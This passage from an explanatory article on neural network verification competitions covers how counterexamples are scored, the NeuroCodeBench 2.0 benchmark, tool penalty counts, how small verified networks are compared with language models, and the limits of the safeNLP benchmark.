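This caused trouble for the competition's scoring. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. But widening the box even slightly changes the problem, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie strictly inside the original box and checked the network's output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the result didn't count against tools that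 had answered "holds". The organisers acknowledge that a different program might classify these borderline cases differently.

A stricter approach is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 pieces of C code that range from single activation functions to complete networks. The right answer for each is known, and general tools for finding errors in software can run on the code directly.

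Ordinary bugs are a further risk. In 2026, NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong answers or invalid counterexamples, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN one. A "holds" verdict, unlike a counterexample, usually comes with nothing to check, so a wrong one is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample or the organisers already knew the answer. The organisers would eventually like to require a proof that a separate program can check.

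### How large are the verified networks?

VGG-16, the largest network in the table, dates from 2014 and has 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The gap is wider for the competition's vision transformers, which are closer in design to a language model but have at most 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and even for changes of 1/255 per pixel, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the selected instances undecided.

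The LipNeXt networks have up to two billion parameters, many more than any network in the competition, but their certificates rely on a Lipschitz constant built into the architecture and involve no search.

The competition does include a language benchmark, safeNLP, with classifiers that recognise, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew the smallest box containing the lists for all the rewordings. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 and refuting 662, but the network it checked has only about 4,000 parameters. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, so a new rewording of the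 sentence may fall outside the box.
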